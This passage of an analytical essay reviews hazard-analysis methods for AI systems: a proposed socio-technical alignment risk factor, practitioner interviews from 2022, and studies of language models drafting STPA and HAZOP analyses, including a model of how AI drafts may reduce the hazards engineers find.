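Agreement also depends on who leads the meeting. In *Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards* (2025), the completeness of the safeguards listed in HAZOP studies varied significantly with the facilitator's experience and tended to improve when teams revisited an earlier study.

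### Judgement that others can inspect

One reply to these results is that hazard analysis may be useful even when teams reach different answers, because each team writes down its judgements for others to inspect and challenge. ASSURANCE partly supports this. After comparing the teams' assumptions, Lauridsen and colleagues could trace differences in their frequency estimates to things like the length of a pipe. They want analysts to report their assumptions clearly enough for the authorities to check, though they concede that complete reporting is difficult.

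However, that inspection took a three-year project in which the teams could explain their reasoning. Most readers have only the document. RIPSHA's gas-tank worksheet, for example, gives no reason for its puzzling severity ratings. Readers can also inspect only what a team wrote, so if nobody thought of patients changing their answers to get a prescription, the worksheet has no row about it for readers to challenge.

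An organisation could test how open its analysis is by giving the worksheet to a second team and asking them to name the three judgements that most affect the ranking and explain the reasons for each. If their explanations do not match the first team's, the worksheet is less open than it looks. To find omissions, the second team would have to write its own list before reading the first team's.

### Adaptation as a number in a risk equation

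Engineers often describe risk as a set of scenarios s, each with a likelihood f and consequences c:

R = {⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ⟩}

Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, argue that this expression has no explicit place for how well an AI system, its operators and their organisation fit together. They add a factor called socio-technical alignment (STA):

R = STA × {⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ⟩}

The factor is above 0 and at most 2. A value below 1 means good alignment, which lowers the risk, and a value above 1 means poor alignment, which raises it.

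Nobody can calculate a risk from this equation yet, because multiplying a list of scenarios by 1.5 has no standard meaning. Flehmig and colleagues say only that the multiplication sign "indicates interaction". With a factor of 2, multiplying the likelihoods would turn a 70% chance into 140%, and multiplying the consequences would turn one death into two, even if only one patient was at risk.

The value of the factor is also undefined. It comes from a function of three scores, for technology, people and organisation:

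STA = f(STA_tech, STA_human, STA_org)

Flehmig and colleagues do not specify the function. Suppose the clinic's scores are 0.6 for a well-explained model, 0.8 for well-trained nurses and 1.6 for managers who put speed first.

| Way of combining the scores | STA | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply them | 0.77 | Falls by 23% |
| Take the average | 1.0 | No change |
| Take the worst | 1.6 | Rises by 60% |

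Flehmig and colleagues require all three parts to be aligned before the factor can fall below 1. This rules out the first answer, but the clinic must still choose between the other two. They propose combining measurements with qualitative judgements, but don't specify the weighting or explain how to turn an interview about safety culture into a value such as 1.6.

The factor can at most double the calculated risk, but in the first example of the clinic, the nurses' changed reading habits made the risk ten times what an analyst would have calculated from their old miss rate. A single factor also changes the risk of every scenario in the same direction, although nurses who rely on the model may be more likely to miss a wrong dose and less likely to leave an urgent message unanswered until evening.

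The case study is of an AI system that warns of dangerous hydrogen concentrations while a ship refuels with liquid hydrogen. Flehmig and colleagues compare a simple design with one that also monitors the AI and checks its input data. They argue that the additions could increase the risk if operators do not understand them or if their advice conflicts with the operators' own judgement. This is a useful warning that new safeguards do not always help. But the comparison is qualitative and assigns no value to the factor, and they accept that it is not formal validation.

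They also acknowledge that the ordinary equation can already include such influences implicitly. An analyst whose likelihoods already allow for inattentive operators would count that inattention twice by adding the factor. It would be simpler to measure the likelihoods that behaviour affects and update them. The clinic could redo its fault-tree calculation each month, auditing drafts to measure the model's error rate and planting errors to measure how often the nurses miss them. RIPSHA's indicators and the combination of FRAM with Bayesian networks attempt something similar in more elaborate ways. In all of these methods, the number covers only the adaptations that someone has included in the risk model.

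### What practitioners thought in 2022

Two sets of interviews from 2022 or earlier record how people who built machine-learning systems then viewed hazard analysis. *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, 2022) reports interviews with eight people, out of 37 approached. Interviewees said that formal methods were mostly confined to regulated industries, and that some organisations avoided looking for hazards for fear of liability for what they found. One participant had tried a new method at a company, which valued the thinking but found the process too complicated for its timetable. Another described a designer whom colleagues left out of hazard discussions "because he doesn't have AI in his title", although he might have known more than the engineers about how users behave.

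Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 practitioners from six companies, mostly for about an hour each. After describing their current work, the practitioners gave their first reactions to FMEA and STPA. Rismani and colleagues concluded that both methods could usefully structure assessments of social and ethical risks but would be hard to fit into a fast-moving industry. Rismani later helped develop PHASE.

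The participants in the larger study specialised in managing ethical risks, so they were probably more receptive than most of their colleagues. They were also judging methods the interviewer had just introduced, so their opinions are weak evidence of how many hazards they would have found by using those methods. The interviews took place before companies widely used AI agents to write software, so complaints about the pace of development may apply even more now. But language models can do some of the work that practitioners had no time for.

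### Language models as aids to analysis

STPA can be very laborious. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's students took nearly two hours to analyse small textbook systems, after two hours of training. In their 2020 review, RIPSHA's developers judged that a full STPA of a whole process plant would take too much effort, and they saw no way to automate it.

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help with an STPA of an app that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 groups of stakeholders and 145 losses. The model suggested 1,159 hazards for these in a few minutes, for under $2, and then merged them into 50 with human supervision.

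Some of the suggested hazards were useful, such as the app recommending trails in dangerous conditions. The analysis also suggested that an operator might stop checking a dashboard after too many notifications, which is an adaptation. But the original count was about 23 times the number of distinct hazards, and those 50 distinct hazards include the lack of a central dashboard, which is better described as a missing safeguard. Hong and colleagues designed new controls for only three of the hazards. Their example had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether developers would have found the same problems unaided.

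*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) summarises several tests of language models. In one, 64% of the responses contained useful information. In another, 19% to 37% of the HAZOP scenarios from four models were valid. Experts had to correct about half of the unsafe commands that ChatGPT-4 suggested for an STPA. Today's models are much more capable, so these figures are a poor guide to their output.

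Siddique's main argument, which does not depend on the model making mistakes, is that an engineer who starts from an AI's draft may find fewer of the hazards missing from it. This could happen because the draft frames the problem, checking it takes time away from looking elsewhere, and the engineer may doubt a hazard that the AI did not mention. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also shorten the schedule.

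If the AI finds a share a of the hazards and an engineer working alone would find a share h, Siddique's formula for one reviewer is:

share found = a + (1 − a) × k × h

Here k is the fraction of the engineer's ability that remains after the four effects. Siddique sets the effects at 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6, which multiply to about 0.1. If a is 65% and h is 85%, the engineer and the AI together find 68%, less than the engineer finds alone.

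The argument is plausible, but Siddique chose these values for illustration and did not measure them. The 0.3 assumes that an engineer who spends 30% of the time searching finds 30% as much. People usually find the most obvious hazards first, so the loss may be smaller. The result also depends on how good the AI is. Siddique puts the break-even point at 74%, but with these values the formula gives about 84%. Above that level, the AI and even a distracted reviewer would together find more than the engineer would alone.

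Siddique recommends other ways of working, including having the engineer write a list before asking the AI what is missing. Siddique calculates that this raises the share found to 90%, slightly more than when three people and an AI work independently. That ranking is unreliable because only the calculation for the larger team allows for shared blind spots. The advice is still sensible and takes little effort to follow.

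A company could test whether engineers miss more hazards when they see an AI's draft before writing their own lists. It would take a system whose hazards it knows well and delete ten of them from the AI's draft. One group of engineers would complete the draft, while another would write their own lists before seeing it. If the first group found three of the missing hazards and the second found seven, the company would have good reason to withhold the draft until its engineers had finished their own lists.
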